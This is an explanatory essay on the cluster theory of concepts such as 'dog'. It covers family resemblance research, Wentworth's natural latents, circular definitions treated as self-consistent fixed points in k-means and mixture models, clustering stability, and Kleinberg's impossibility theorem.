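# Can a concept like "dog" be explained as a self-consistent cluster, and what fixes the axes?

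## What does it mean to say that dogs form a cluster?

Everyday words such as "dog", "chair" and "bird" name categories, which are groups of things that people treat as equivalent for some purpose, although no two members are exactly alike. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about what makes something a member of a category. One answer is to treat each thing as a point whose position represents its properties, and a category as a cluster of points that lie close together. On this account, a dog is whatever resembles the typical dog, and the typical dog is roughly the average of the dogs. Psychologists began testing ideas like this in the 1970s, and computer scientists use the same picture in programs that sort unlabelled data into groups.

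### Seven animals on a graph

Suppose someone weighs seven animals, measures their muzzles and counts their barks. The figures are invented and round.

| Animal | Weight (kg) | Muzzle (cm) | Barks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 20 | 9 | 40 |
| Dog 2 | 24 | 10 | 50 |
| Dog 3 | 28 | 11 | 60 |
| Cat 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cat 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Cat 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Pekinese | 5 | 2 | 50 |

Each column is one property of a thing, treated as a coordinate. We call it an axis or a feature. With only two features, weight and muzzle length, every animal is a point on a sheet of graph paper, and that sheet is the feature space. A third feature makes the space three-dimensional. The same arithmetic works with a hundred features, though nobody can draw that space.

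A metric is the rule that turns two points' coordinates into a distance. The usual one is Euclidean distance, the kind a ruler gives: square the difference on each axis, add the squares and take the square root. Dogs 1 and 2 differ by 4 kg and 1 cm, so they lie √(16 + 1) ≈ 4.1 apart. Dog 1 and Cat 3 differ by 15 kg and 6 cm, which puts them √(225 + 36) ≈ 16.2 apart. Other metrics exist. The Manhattan metric simply adds the differences, and gives 5 for the two dogs. (Adding kilograms to centimetres already takes for granted how much each of them should count.)

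If we leave out the Pekinese for now, no two of the other three dogs are more than 8.3 apart, and none is within 16 of a cat. A cluster is a group of points like this, which lie closer to one another than to the rest. Its prototype is a summary of it, such as the average member, which is 24 kg and 10 cm for the dogs and 4 kg and 3 cm for the cats. Membership is which cluster a point belongs to, or to what degree. The simplest rule assigns each point to the nearest prototype. In *Conceptual Coherence*, Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors (2024) work with a theory of this kind, in which concepts are regions of a space. They point out that a set of prototypes and a Euclidean metric are enough to divide the whole space into regions, one per prototype. The theory also allows for degrees, since an animal closer to the dog prototype is a more typical dog.

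When we put the Pekinese back, it lies 1.4 from the cat prototype and 20.6 from the dog prototype, so the rule classifies it as a cat. If we add barking as a third axis, it lies 50.0 from the cat prototype and still 20.6 from the dog prototype, so the rule classifies it as a dog, even though the animal hasn't changed. Someone who already knew that a Pekinese is a dog would have good reason to count barks, but it's less clear why anyone else would.

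Clusters are useful because they let people make predictions. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors observe that a listener who is told that something is a dog can expect four legs, a tail, barking, a mostly carnivorous diet and a home near humans. A listener who is told only that it is a mammal can expect much less, because mammals range from shrews to blue whales.

### Why strict definitions fail

The older approach to categories looks for a strict definition, a list of properties that all members and only members have, but such lists quickly fail for everyday words. A dog that loses a leg is still a dog, and penguins and ostriches are birds even though they can't fly. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of Fred, who has nine fingers. If the definition of a human required ten fingers, Fred would not be one, yet people still consider him a human with nine fingers.

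In 1953, Ludwig Wittgenstein proposed an alternative that he called family resemblance. The things a word covers may be linked by overlapping similarities, as relatives are. One member has features A and B, the next has B and C, the next has C and D, and there is no feature they all share. In *Family Resemblances*, the psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975) developed a way to measure this.

Their main experiment used six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with 20 items in each. Earlier volunteers had rated on a seven-point scale how well each item fitted their idea of its category. In the furniture category, chairs were rated highest and telephones lowest. Rosch and Mervis then gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to write down its features, with 20 students working on each item. Each feature's weight was the number of items in the category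 that had it, from 1 to 20, and an item's family resemblance score was the sum of its features' weights. A high score means that an item has much in common with the rest of its category.

Strict definitions fit the categories poorly. In four of the six categories, only one feature applied to all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. Even the shared features often didn't distinguish members from non-members ("you eat it", for fruit). Family resemblance closely tracked typicality. The rank correlation between an item's family resemblance score and its typicality (1 would mean identical orderings) ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 features in common, and the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suspected that strict definitions seem so reasonable because people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, and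 those examples share many features.

The same pattern appeared for photographs of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.94. Typical members also had less in common with neighbouring categories. For example, more typical cars shared fewer features with trucks, buses and motorcycles (a correlation of −0.86).

Correlations like these could arise just because typical items are more familiar, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories from meaningless strings of letters. No letter occurred in every string of a category, but some strings shared more letters with the others. In one version, students made an average of 2.4 errors learning the strings with the most overlap and 9.5 learning those with the least. After practice, they also recognised the high-overlap strings faster, and they later ranked them as more typical. These differences disappeared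 when all the strings overlapped equally. Because the experimenters set the overlap themselves, it is hard to attribute the effect to familiarity.

Other volunteers rated how similar each pair of items in a category was, and a computer program placed the items in a space so that similar ones lay close together. The most typical items ended up nearest the centre, however many dimensions the program used and however the researchers rotated the axes. (Rotation mixes the features but preserves Euclidean distances, so it could hardly have moved anything out of the centre.) A typical item in these experiments is a real chair or car, whereas the average dog may match no living animal. Still, the item that has most in common with the others tends to be close to the average.

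Dogs appeared only in the instructions, which described a retriever or a German shepherd as "a very doggy dog" and a Pekinese as a less doggy one. A larger limitation is that the students already knew the categories. They listed features that occur to English-speaking adults, for things the researchers had already grouped. Rosch and Mervis presented family resemblance as a description of how categories are structured, without claiming that people follow it as a procedure, and allowed that separate, listable features "may be an analytic myth". The experiments are therefore strong evidence that familiar categories have a dense middle and thin edges, but much weaker evidence about how people arrive at those categories.

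### Clusters in the world

Categories may have this shape because the world does. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues argued for this explanation a year later in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976). They pointed out that some combinations of properties are more common than others. Creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur are, and things that look like chairs are more likely to be good for sitting on than things that look like cats are. If every combination were equally common, they wrote, it would be reasonable to think that a child meets the world as a continuum and learns from adults where to divide it. In a feature space, things that share properties that often occur together form a crowded patch with emptier space around it.

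Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning and AI, extended the picture to everything. His "thingspace" is a feature space with at least one axis for every distinct characteristic a thing could have, so a single point holds all the information about one robin. Mass and volume are two of the axes, and because heavier robins are also bigger, robins plotted on those two fall roughly along a line. Density can have an axis too, although it follows from mass and volume, and the robin's DNA would supply millions more.

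He suggests that all the world's birds, plotted in such a space, might look like a cluster of galaxies. Robins, sparrows, canaries and pigeons would be near the centre, with eagles and falcons close by and penguins and ostriches further out. He stresses that the "structure-in-the-world" came first, and that people formed the category by observing it. A definition such as "feathered flying things" then only has to direct the listener to the right cluster, so it needn't be discarded because penguins don't fly.

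In his bird example, the distances between the birds are meant to match, as well as possible, how similar the birds look to humans, so it would be surprising if the clusters did not match human categories. The bundles of features that Rosch and colleagues describe are evidence that the clusters also depend partly on the world, because feathers and wings occur together regardless of who is looking. But thingspace contains every axis anyone could think of, and the essay gives no rule for weighting them that doesn't depend on human perception.

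### What a child must already have

A different argument for putting categories before words starts from how quickly people learn words. John Wentworth, who works on a mathematical theory of abstraction, makes this argument in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024). He asks how many possible rules there would be if people learned "dog" purely as a rule for classifying a picture as a dog or not.

For example, a picture made of two pixels, each black or white, can take 4 forms. A rule gives a yes or a no for each form, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Each labelled form eliminates half of the remaining rules, so it takes all four labels to get down to one rule.

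A one-megabyte image consists of 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for classifying each image as a dog or not. A learner would need about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples to identify an arbitrary rule. Five examples would divide the number of candidate rules by 32, which is negligible at this scale. Yet people usually understand what someone means by "dog" after the speaker points at one to five dogs. Allowing for ambiguous cases changes the numbers but doesn't solve the problem.

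Wentworth concludes that people do nearly all the work of learning a word like "dog" before anyone says it. They notice patterns in the world without labels. By the time somebody points and says "dog", the listener has a fairly short list of things the word might mean, so a few examples are enough to choose among them.

The figure of one to five examples is an everyday observation, and Wentworth cites no experiment for it. It probably also understates how much learning is involved. One reader commented under the post that anyone who picks up "dog" that fast has already learned about objects, animals, heads and legs, and needs only the few differences that set dogs apart from other mammals. The argument survives this objection because the learning still has to happen, only earlier. But the number of examples alone can't establish where the learner's short list of possible meanings comes from.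 Either clusters in the world or an inborn tendency, common to all humans, to notice some similarities and ignore others could supply it.

Wentworth leans towards the view that the cluster is in the world. Two people who have never met the same dogs still mean the same thing by "dog", so the word should refer to something a person can work out from any typical sample of dogs. Shared human biases could also explain some of that agreement, but the animals would still need to have features for those biases to act on.

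### Two problems

Wentworth was rightly suspicious of the phrase "any typical sample of dogs." If dogs are the things that resemble the average dog, we need the average to decide which animals are dogs, but we can't calculate it until we know which animals to include. This difficulty wasn't apparent in the table of seven animals because the first column already labeled the dogs.

The other problem is that every distance depends on which axes we choose and how much each one counts, which is why the Pekinese could be grouped with the cats and then with the dogs again. There are practically endless axes to choose from. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors note that any two objects have something in common, even a zebra and a crosswalk, and that psychologists have struggled to find a principled way to weight the features that matter.

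Circularity and the choice of axes are separate problems, though they are easy to confuse. In the comments under *Natural Latents*, a reader objected that appealing to clusters had not removed the circularity. The reader argued that a person must already understand what dogs are like to know that genomes, fur and barking are the relevant properties, so the explanation had only moved the choice from objects to properties. Wentworth replied that two definitions can refer to each other and still determine an answer, as a pair of simultaneous equations can. He agreed, though, that the choice of axes is "a separate degree of freedom which has to be handled somehow".

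## Is it circular to define dogs by what dogs are like?

The charge that the cluster account of dogs is circular combines two complaints. The first is that nobody could start applying the definition, since the average and the list of dogs each depend on the other. The second is that the definition has no content. Someone could group a poodle, a cat and a teapot, call them "dogs", and define dogs as whatever resembles the average of that group. If every group met the definition in this way, it would exclude nothing.

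### When two definitions determine an answer

Wentworth gave his fullest reply in May 2024, in *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, where he treats definitions as equations. Suppose x is defined as y − 1, and y is defined as x/2. Each definition uses the other, but solving them together gives x = −2 and y = −1, the only pair of numbers that satisfies both.

We can also reach the same solution by starting with a guess. If we start with x = 0, the second definition gives y = 0, and the first then gives x = −1. Repeating these steps gives x = −1.5, then −1.75, and the values keep getting closer to −2. In this case, any starting value works.

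If x is still y − 1 but y is defined as x + 1, the second equation is only the first one rearranged. Setting x to 3 and y to 4 satisfies both, as does setting them to 100 and 101. Any number could be x.

In the comments under *Natural Latents*, Wentworth states the general rule for two definitions that refer to each other, x = f(y) and y = g(x). If g is the inverse of f, meaning that it undoes whatever f does, every y gives a solution, with x = f(y). Otherwise, the equations usually have only isolated solutions, because each equation graphs as a curve, and two different curves usually cross at separate points.

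Two different equations don't always have isolated solutions. The equations x = y − 1 and y = x + 2 describe parallel lines, so they have no solution, although neither is a rearrangement of the other. The equations x = y and y = |x| are also different, but both hold whenever x and y are the same non-negative number. Wentworth claims only that non-redundant equations "typically" have isolated solutions, so we still have to check each particular pair of definitions.

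His example of an empty pair of definitions is a landlord's answer to a tenant who asks which dogs count as big. The landlord says that a big dog is any dog that isn't small, and a small dog is any dog that isn't big. Each definition follows from the other, so the second adds nothing to the first.

The four dogs in the earlier table, counting the Pekinese, weigh 5, 20, 24 and 28 kg. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label each of them big or small, and all 16 satisfy the landlord's definitions, including the one in which the Pekinese is the only big dog.

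The landlord could repair his definitions without removing the circle. Suppose a big dog is one whose weight is closer to the average big dog's than to the average small dog's, and a small dog is the reverse. If we label the 5 kg and 20 kg dogs small, the small dogs average 12.5 kg and the big dogs 26 kg. The 20 kg dog is then closer to the big average, so the labelling is inconsistent. Of the seven ways to divide four dogs into two groups, only one fits these definitions, with the Pekinese in one group and the other three dogs in the other.

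The repaired definitions rule out 14 of the 16 labellings because they use the dogs' weights, whereas the landlord's original answers would fit any four dogs. The remaining two labellings differ only in which group is called "big", because swapping the names leaves every comparison intact. Pointing at one dog and calling it big would decide between them.

### Clustering as a pair of equations

A standard clustering method called k-means applies the same repair to points with any number of features. Let x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ be the points, and let k be the number of clusters, which the user chooses. Write μⱼ for the prototype of cluster j, and c(i) for the cluster that point i belongs to. The two definitions are:

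Membership: c(i) = the j for which ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖² is smallest

Prototype: μⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σ xᵢ, summed over the nⱼ points with c(i) = j

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance. In words, each point joins the nearest prototype, and each prototype is the mean of its points.

These equations can't be rearrangements of each other. A prototype can usually move a little without any point changing sides, so the memberships alone don't determine which prototype positions produced them. The averaging rule can give a single position for each prototype only because it also uses the points themselves.

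The k-means program solves the pair as we did with x and y. It guesses some prototypes, assigns every point to the nearest one, recalculates the means, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Memberships and prototypes that reproduce each other are self-consistent, and mathematicians call this result a fixed point.

The k-means equations always have a solution if there are at least k distinct points, unlike the equations of two parallel lines. Each grouping can be scored by the sum of the squared distances from the points to their own clusters' prototypes. There are finitely many groupings, so at least one has the lowest sum. In that grouping, no point can be nearer to another cluster's prototype than to its own, because moving the point to that cluster would lower the sum further.

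### Four points with two answers

The smallest useful example has four points at the corners of a rectangle: A at (0,0), B at (0,2), C at (3,0) and D at (3,2). We want to group them into two clusters.

| Grouping | Prototypes | Does it reproduce itself? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B} and {C,D} | (0, 1) and (3, 1) | Yes | 4 |
| {A,C} and {B,D} | (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 2) | Yes | 9 |
| {A} and {B,C,D} | (0, 0) and (2, 1.33) | No, B moves to A | 8.67 |
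| {A,D} and {B,C} | (1.5, 1) and (1.5, 1) | Every point is tied | 13 |

When A and B form the left cluster, A's squared distance is 1 to its own prototype and 10 to the other. The rectangle is symmetrical, so the same figures hold for the other three points, and no point switches clusters. Grouping the points into a lower and an upper pair also works. A's squared distance is then 2.25 to its own prototype and 6.25 to the other.

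Leaving A by itself doesn't work. B is closer to A (squared distance 4) than to the mean of B, C and D (4.44), so B joins A, and the program reaches the left and right pairs one step later. The other three ways to isolate a single corner fail for the same reason. Pairing the diagonal corners puts both prototypes at the same point, so the nearest-prototype rule can't assign any corner to a group, and a slight nudge to either prototype destroys the grouping.

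This answers the complaint about content. Only two of the seven ways to split four points into two groups pass without a tie, and both are isolated. If we shift the prototypes of the left and right pairs slightly, each point stays nearest to the same prototype, and the next round of averaging returns the prototypes to exactly where they were.

A grouping can be self-consistent without being a good fit. The lower and upper pairs reproduce themselves with an error of 9, while the grouping that isolates A has a lower error but does not reproduce itself. A program that starts near the lower and upper pairs will stay there, even though a better grouping exists.

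We could also remove the circle by defining the clusters as the grouping with the smallest total squared distance. To find it, we would calculate that total for all seven possible groupings, without needing to know any memberships beforehand. The circular pair of equations would then be only a shortcut for finding the answer, though a necessary one with more animals, since even 100 can be divided into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. This approach requires us to accept squared distance as the standard of a good grouping, and the shortcut sometimes stops at a grouping that isn't the best one.

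### Membership by degrees

Real categories have unclear cases, and *Natural Latents* allows things to count as dogs to different degrees. A mixture of Gaussians is a soft version of k-means that does the same. It treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points, dense in the middle and thin at the edges. Cluster j has a share πⱼ of all the points, a centre μⱼ and a spread Sⱼ, and N(xᵢ; μⱼ, Sⱼ) is the density of its cloud at point i. Write rᵢⱼ for the degree to which point i belongs to cluster j. The equations are:

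rᵢⱼ = πⱼ N(xᵢ; μⱼ, Sⱼ) divided by the sum of πₘ N(xᵢ; μₘ, Sₘ) over all clusters m

πⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ

μⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ xᵢ / Σᵢ rᵢⱼ

Sⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ (xᵢ − μⱼ)(xᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ / Σᵢ rᵢⱼ

The first equation gives the memberships when the clouds are known, and the other three give the clouds when the memberships are known. The usual algorithm for solving them, expectation–maximisation (EM), alternates between these two steps, as k-means does.

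If both shares are fixed at one half and both clouds are round with a standard deviation of 1, the left and right pairs of the four corners remain almost unchanged. A belongs to the left cluster to a degree of 0.988, and the small pull from C and D moves the left prototype from (0, 1) to about (0.04, 1).

The lower and upper pairs don't survive. With clouds that wide, each prototype is pulled so strongly by the opposite pair that the two drift together until they meet in the middle. If we narrow the clouds to a standard deviation of 0.7, this second answer comes back, with prototypes at heights of about 0.04 and 1.96. So the assumed width of a cluster can decide whether a grouping counts as self-consistent at all. (In the full version the width isn't assumed, since it has an equation of its own.)

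Hard memberships allow only finitely many solutions, because each grouping has just one set of means. Soft memberships vary continuously, so showing that their solutions are locally unique takes a separate argument. In *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, Wentworth says that EM gives locally unique solutions for almost all data sets, but he offers no proof. An exception would be data spread perfectly evenly around a ring, where every line through the centre gives an equally good split. The solutions would then form a continuum, which is the failure he most wants to rule out.

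### What philosophers say about circular definitions

The traditional theory of definition sets two requirements, and neither forbids the defined word from appearing on both sides of a definition, although philosophers have usually treated circularity as a serious fault. *Definitions*, by Anil Gupta and Stephen Mackereth (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008, revised 2023), explains the requirements. A definition must not let anyone prove new facts about other matters, such as the moon (conservativeness), and it must allow every sentence that uses the new word to be replaced by one that doesn't (eliminability).

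One of their examples defines a property G of numbers. A number has G if it is 0 and at least one of 0 and 1 has G, or if it is 1 and neither of them has G. The number 1 can't have G, because it would have G only if it didn't. So 0 must have G, because if neither number had it, 1 would. Having G therefore means being 0. The definition is only superficially circular, and the traditional theory accepts it for the same reason that Wentworth accepts x = y − 1 and y = x/2.

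The theory is stricter than Wentworth about definitions with several solutions. Under a test from the logician Alessandro Padoa, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a definition fails if the same underlying facts allow two different interpretations of the new word. The four corners are such a case because the same coordinates allow two groupings, so the k-means pair would fail as a definition of the clusters, though "the grouping with the lowest cost" would pass wherever there is no tie.

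Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed a more permissive approach, the revision theory, in a 1993 book about truth. They were interested in sentences such as "What I am now saying is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. They proposed that a circular definition gives us a rule for improving a guess about which things the word applies to. We start with any guess, apply the rule repeatedly, and see which verdicts stop changing.

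The encyclopedia illustrates their approach with a property G that belongs to Socrates, to Plato if Plato has G, to Aristotle if Aristotle doesn't have G, and to nobody else. Whatever the initial guess about who has G, from the first revision onwards Socrates has it and the philosopher Xenocrates doesn't. Plato keeps the status the guess gave him, while Aristotle's changes at every revision.

The k-means program is also a rule for revising guesses, so we can sort questions about the four corners in the same way. A and D are in different clusters in both stable groupings, so the question of whether they belong together is like the one about Socrates. Whether A and B belong together depends on where the program starts, as it does for Plato. No question behaves like the one about Aristotle, because every k-means step that changes the memberships lowers the total squared distance from the points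 to their cluster centers, so the program can never return to a grouping it has left.

Revision theory thus allows a circular definition to be meaningful even though it leaves some cases open. Gupta and Mackereth argue that a genuine concept need not sharply separate what it applies to from what it doesn't, since that requirement would rule out ordinary words such as "bald". A defender of the cluster account could say the same about "dog". Revision theory mostly uses classical logic, but Standefer's *Non-classical circular definitions* develops complete proof systems for circular definitions in two non-classical schemes.

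### Can anyone use the definition?

A definition can have a definite solution and still be useless to someone who wants to know whether the animal in front of them is a dog. In 1997, Lloyd Humberstone drew a relevant distinction between two kinds of circularity. A definition is analytically circular if the concept appears in its own conditions, and inferentially circular if any argument from those conditions to the conclusion that the concept applies would be circular. He held that an analytically circular definition can still be informative, as long as it isn't inferentially circular.

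Garcia (2024), in *Circular Definitions of ‘Good’ and the Good of Circular Definitions*, illustrates the distinction with two deliberately silly definitions from the philosopher John Burgess. In the first, a cow is anything that King Charles believes to be a cow. The word "cow" appears on both sides, but we can find out what the king believes without first deciding whether the animal is a cow. In the second, a cow is anything that he knows to be a cow. Since nobody can know a falsehood, we would have to establish that the animal is a cow before we could say he knows it is one.

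The cluster definition of "dog" only partly passes this test. If we already have the dog prototype, we can measure a new animal and compare the distances without first deciding whether it is a dog. But we can't confirm all the memberships one by one from scratch, because the prototype depends on them. The clustering program avoids this problem by starting with guessed memberships and checking at the end whether the memberships reproduce themselves.

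Humberstone's test may be too demanding. Burgess (2008), in *When is circularity in definitions benign?*, argues that some definitions widely thought to be harmless would fail it, including definitions of colours by how things tend to look. He says that when people apply a colour word, they reason towards what they are justified in asserting, which is a lower standard than establishing the truth. Provisional memberships fit well with that view, although Burgess was writing about concepts such as colour, not about clustering.

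Garcia's own example is the theory that a thing has value if there are reasons to favour it. If an evil demon threatened to torture someone for not admiring a saucer of mud, that would be a reason to admire the mud, even though it is worthless. Garcia therefore defends a circular version of the theory, in which the reasons must come from properties that make the thing valuable. This version excludes the mud, which the non-circular version counted as valuable.

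Garcia's definition differs from the dog case because only someone who can already judge what makes things valuable could apply it. He accepts this, and borrows Burgess's point that a definition may clarify a concept for people who already have it, even if it can't teach the concept to anyone else. A clustering program starts with no concept of a dog and may still put the dogs in one group. In that respect, the cluster definition does more than the circular definitions philosophers usually defend.

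### What the reply takes as given

Wentworth's reply shows that "dogs resemble the typical dog" and "the typical dog is the average of the dogs" can together restrict which animals are dogs, and that a learner can begin without knowing the answer. It doesn't show that the animals people call dogs form one of the self-consistent groups. We would have to measure animals to find out, because the equations work equally well on data with no natural groups.

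Someone also has to choose which things to measure. If the sample contains only dogs, asking for two clusters will split the dogs into two groups, as happened with the landlord's weights. We also need a way to choose the number of clusters. For the four corners, the smallest possible total squared distance from the points to their cluster centres is 13 with one cluster, 4 with two, 2 with three, and 0 when every point has its own cluster. We can't choose the number by minimizing this total, because adding clusters keeps lowering it until every point has its own.

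We can't calculate a distance or a mean in either equation without coordinates, so we also have to supply the features and the metric. This leaves the objection about choosing the features unanswered.

Finally, the equations find groups without naming them. Wentworth recommends that people who aren't doing mathematics give a few examples instead of definitions, which fits his account of how people learn words. But if several groupings are self-consistent, the speaker and listener may have settled on different ones. Wentworth considers this tolerable when the possibilities are few and separate, and the four-point example had only two.

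## How many self-consistent answers are there?

The four corners of a rectangle had two self-consistent groupings, and Wentworth expects real data to behave similarly. In *Natural Latents* he writes that clustering programs end at one of a "relatively small and typically discrete set" of answers, and that most clusters match from run to run. He compares this to two people who may take different books from the same shelf, which the environment has stocked.

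If the self-consistent answers formed a continuum, the observer could choose any of them, and a million separate answers would leave almost as much freedom. So it matters both whether the answers are separate and how many there are. To test the claim, we keep the features and the metric fixed and look only at the groupings.

### Separate answers and continuous ones

Let F be one full round of k-means updating. Prototypes μ are self-consistent when a round leaves them unchanged, so that F(μ) = μ. If a round also leaves μ + δ unchanged for some small nonzero δ, then μ + δ is another self-consistent answer close to the first. If there is no such δ, the original answer is isolated.

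For small nudges, F approximately multiplies δ by a matrix J, the derivative of F at μ. The answer is certainly isolated if J leaves no nudge unchanged (that is, if 1 is not an eigenvalue of J). For example, in Wentworth's equations x = y − 1 and y = x/2, each round halves any nudge, so the solution is isolated. His redundant pair leaves every nudge unchanged.

When k-means runs on a finite set of points and no point is tied between prototypes, J is zero, because nudging the prototypes slightly doesn't move any point to another cluster. As we saw, hard memberships allow only finitely many solutions, and *Qualitative properties of the minimum sum-of-squares clustering problem* proves the same, under a mild condition, for the solutions with the smallest sum of squared distances. So Wentworth is right that the answers are discrete, but for k-means this is nearly automatic and tells us little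 about the animals.

### A round heap split in two

There can be a continuum of self-consistent answers when the points are so numerous that they form a smooth cloud. For example, a round two-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 is densest in the middle and thins out equally in every direction. It contains one group, but we ask k-means to find two.

Any straight line through the heap's centre divides it into two self-consistent clusters. The points on each side lie on average √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 from the line, so the two prototypes sit directly opposite each other, each 0.80 from the centre. The places equally far from both prototypes are exactly the places on the line, so assigning each point to its nearest prototype reproduces the same cut. The average squared distance to the nearest prototype is 2 − 2/π ≈ 1.36 whatever the line's angle, so it gives no reason to prefer one cut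 over another.

In the nudge test, only a rotation of the prototypes persists unchanged. If we push them further apart by equal amounts, the cut stays where it was and the next round brings them back to 0.80. If we slide both by 0.1 along the line joining them, the cut moves too, but the new means are only about 0.064 out of place. If we turn both by one degree about the centre, the cut and the new means also turn by one degree.

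A slight stretch removes the continuum. If the heap is 10% wider along one axis, only two cuts are self-consistent, one across the long axis and one along it. A small tilt away from the cut across the long axis shrinks by about 17% per round, while a small tilt away from the other grows by 21%. From almost any start, the program therefore ends up cutting across the long axis. This answer is isolated and repeatable and has the lowest error, even though there is still only one heap.

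### How often programs stop in different places

Real data sets can have a vast number of self-consistent answers, and Dicks and Wales (2023) note in *Evolution of K-means solution landscapes with the addition of dataset outliers* that nobody can list them all except in trivial cases. They treat the squared error of a grouping as height in a landscape, so that each k-means solution is a low point. To map the landscapes of two small data sets and of versions with added outliers, they ran k-means from a million random starting positions and discarded the duplicates.

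One data set contains four measurements for each of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. Only low barriers separate most k-means solutions from the best one, a structure Dicks and Wales call a funnel. A small change to a solution is often enough for the program to reach a better one, although it can get stuck in regions with higher barriers. This partly supports Wentworth, since many solutions need not mean many different kinds of grouping. But the groups don't match the species, because only one species forms a clear cluster. The other two overlap, and k-means can't separate them. A single distant outlier can also end up with its own prototype, leaving one fewer for the flowers.

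Wu, Dicks and Wales (2023), in *Archetypal solution spaces for clustering gene expression datasets*, applied the method to gene activity in tumours and compared the groupings with clinical diagnoses. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for one no better than chance. For 40 bladder tumours of three types, the grouping with the lowest objective value scored 0.150, and another self-consistent grouping scored 0.665.

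They also examined three data sets, each with two types of diagnosis. Using more genes produced more solutions, but more of them resembled the best one, as Wentworth would hope. Each landscape formed a single funnel. Even so, the highest agreement between any solution and the diagnoses was 0.905 in one data set, 0.613 in another and only 0.068 in the third, so an answer that is easy to find again may still have almost nothing to do with the diagnosis.

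Users of clustering software may not notice that other answers exist. Douglas Steinley analysed 2 real and 810 simulated data sets and concluded that the k-means results from commercial packages were most likely only local optima, meaning that small changes to the grouping would not improve it but a quite different grouping might be better. The packages offered no reasonable way to try other starting points.

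*Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees* (2025) shows with a counterexample that k-means can stop even before it reaches a local optimum. This can happen when a point is equally far from two prototypes. For example, suppose three points lie on a line at 0, 4 and 6, with 0 and 4 grouped together. The prototypes are then 2 and 6, and the point at 4 is equally far from both. If the program leaves that point in its group, k-means stops with a cost of 8. Moving the upper prototype slightly towards 4 would lower the cost, and grouping 4 with 6 would reduce it to 2. Experiments in the same paper confirm that k-means also misses local optima in practice.

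All these results concern k-means. Mixture fitting also improves a starting guess step by step, so it can reach different answers from different starting guesses, but none of these studies measured how often that happens.

### Agreement between samples

People learn the word "dog" from different dogs, so the word is more useful if different samples produce the same groups. Statisticians test this by clustering two samples from the same source, matching up the cluster names, and counting how many points the two results place differently. They often choose the number of clusters that gives the least disagreement.

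This method has a serious weakness, which von Luxburg (2010) explains in *Clustering Stability* using an idealised program that always finds the best-scoring grouping. As the samples grow, the disagreement falls to zero whenever one grouping scores better than all others, even if the number of clusters is wrong. Suppose the data have three clusters, two of them close together, and we ask for two clusters. The program merges the close pair every time. If the three clusters instead form a perfectly symmetrical triangle, three mergers are equally good, and two samples lead to different ones with probability 2/3.

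So for the idealised program, stability depends on whether the best answer is unique. Von Luxburg calls this "distressing", because natural data are rarely perfectly symmetrical. Neither the round heap nor the slightly stretched one contains two groups, but the stretched heap would still pass the test with large enough samples, while different samples from the round heap would keep giving different answers.

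Real programs start from random guesses, which makes the test more informative. When k-means is run with three clusters on data from two well-separated Gaussians on a line, with suitable starting points, it splits one Gaussian about half the time and the other about half the time. When it is run with two clusters, it finds the same two with high probability. Asking for too many clusters therefore tends to make the results unstable.

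Asking for too few clusters can give either a consistent answer or a varying one. Von Luxburg describes three Gaussian groups centred at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7), which k-means had to divide into two clusters. When the groups held equal numbers of points, it nearly always merged the top two. When the top right group held 60% of the points, it sometimes merged the left two instead.

The proofs for real programs cover only the simple case of two groups on a line, and von Luxburg expects the conclusions to hold for around 10 clusters rather than 100. People have words for far more than 10 kinds of thing. Instability is still a good reason to doubt that a grouping could be the shared meaning of a word, but stability is much weaker evidence that it is.

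### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Perhaps a better clustering method would avoid these problems. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can have three properties that each seem reasonable:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number, as when we switch from metres to centimetres, leaves the groups unchanged.
- **Richness:** every possible grouping is the method's answer for some set of distances.
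- **Consistency:** the groups stay the same if we move members of the same group closer together and members of different groups further apart.

Richness, scale invariance and consistency can't all hold. By richness, there are distances A for which the method gives every animal its own category, and distances B for which it puts all the animals in one. If we multiply B by a large enough number, every distance becomes greater than the corresponding distance in A. By scale invariance, the method still puts all the animals in one category. But we could also get these larger distances by starting from A and moving separate categories further apart, so by consistency the method must give every animal its own category, which is a contradiction.

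K-means gives up richness because it only returns the number of clusters the user chose. Most replies to Kleinberg question consistency instead. Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, point out that moving a group's members closer together can leave them in two tight subgroups. The sensible answer may then have one more cluster, but consistency forbids the change.

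One proposal is to first choose the number of clusters whose last added cluster reduces the lowest cost by the largest factor. For the four corners, a second cluster divides the lowest cost by 3.25 and a third divides it by only 2, so this rule picks two. Consistency is then required only when the chosen number stays the same. With this change, single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two nearest groups, has all three properties on any data.

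K-means has them only when the clusters are roughly equal in size and very well separated. The theorem requires every point to be more than 5.3 times closer to its own centre than to any other. The Pekinese from the first example is only about 2.4 times closer to the dog prototype than to the cat prototype, even with barks counted.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues also describe an earlier reply by Ben-David and Ackerman, who applied the three conditions to a score for groupings. Consistency then requires only that a grouping's score doesn't get worse when its groups become tighter and further apart. A score can meet all three conditions, but a different grouping's score might improve more and end up better than the original's.

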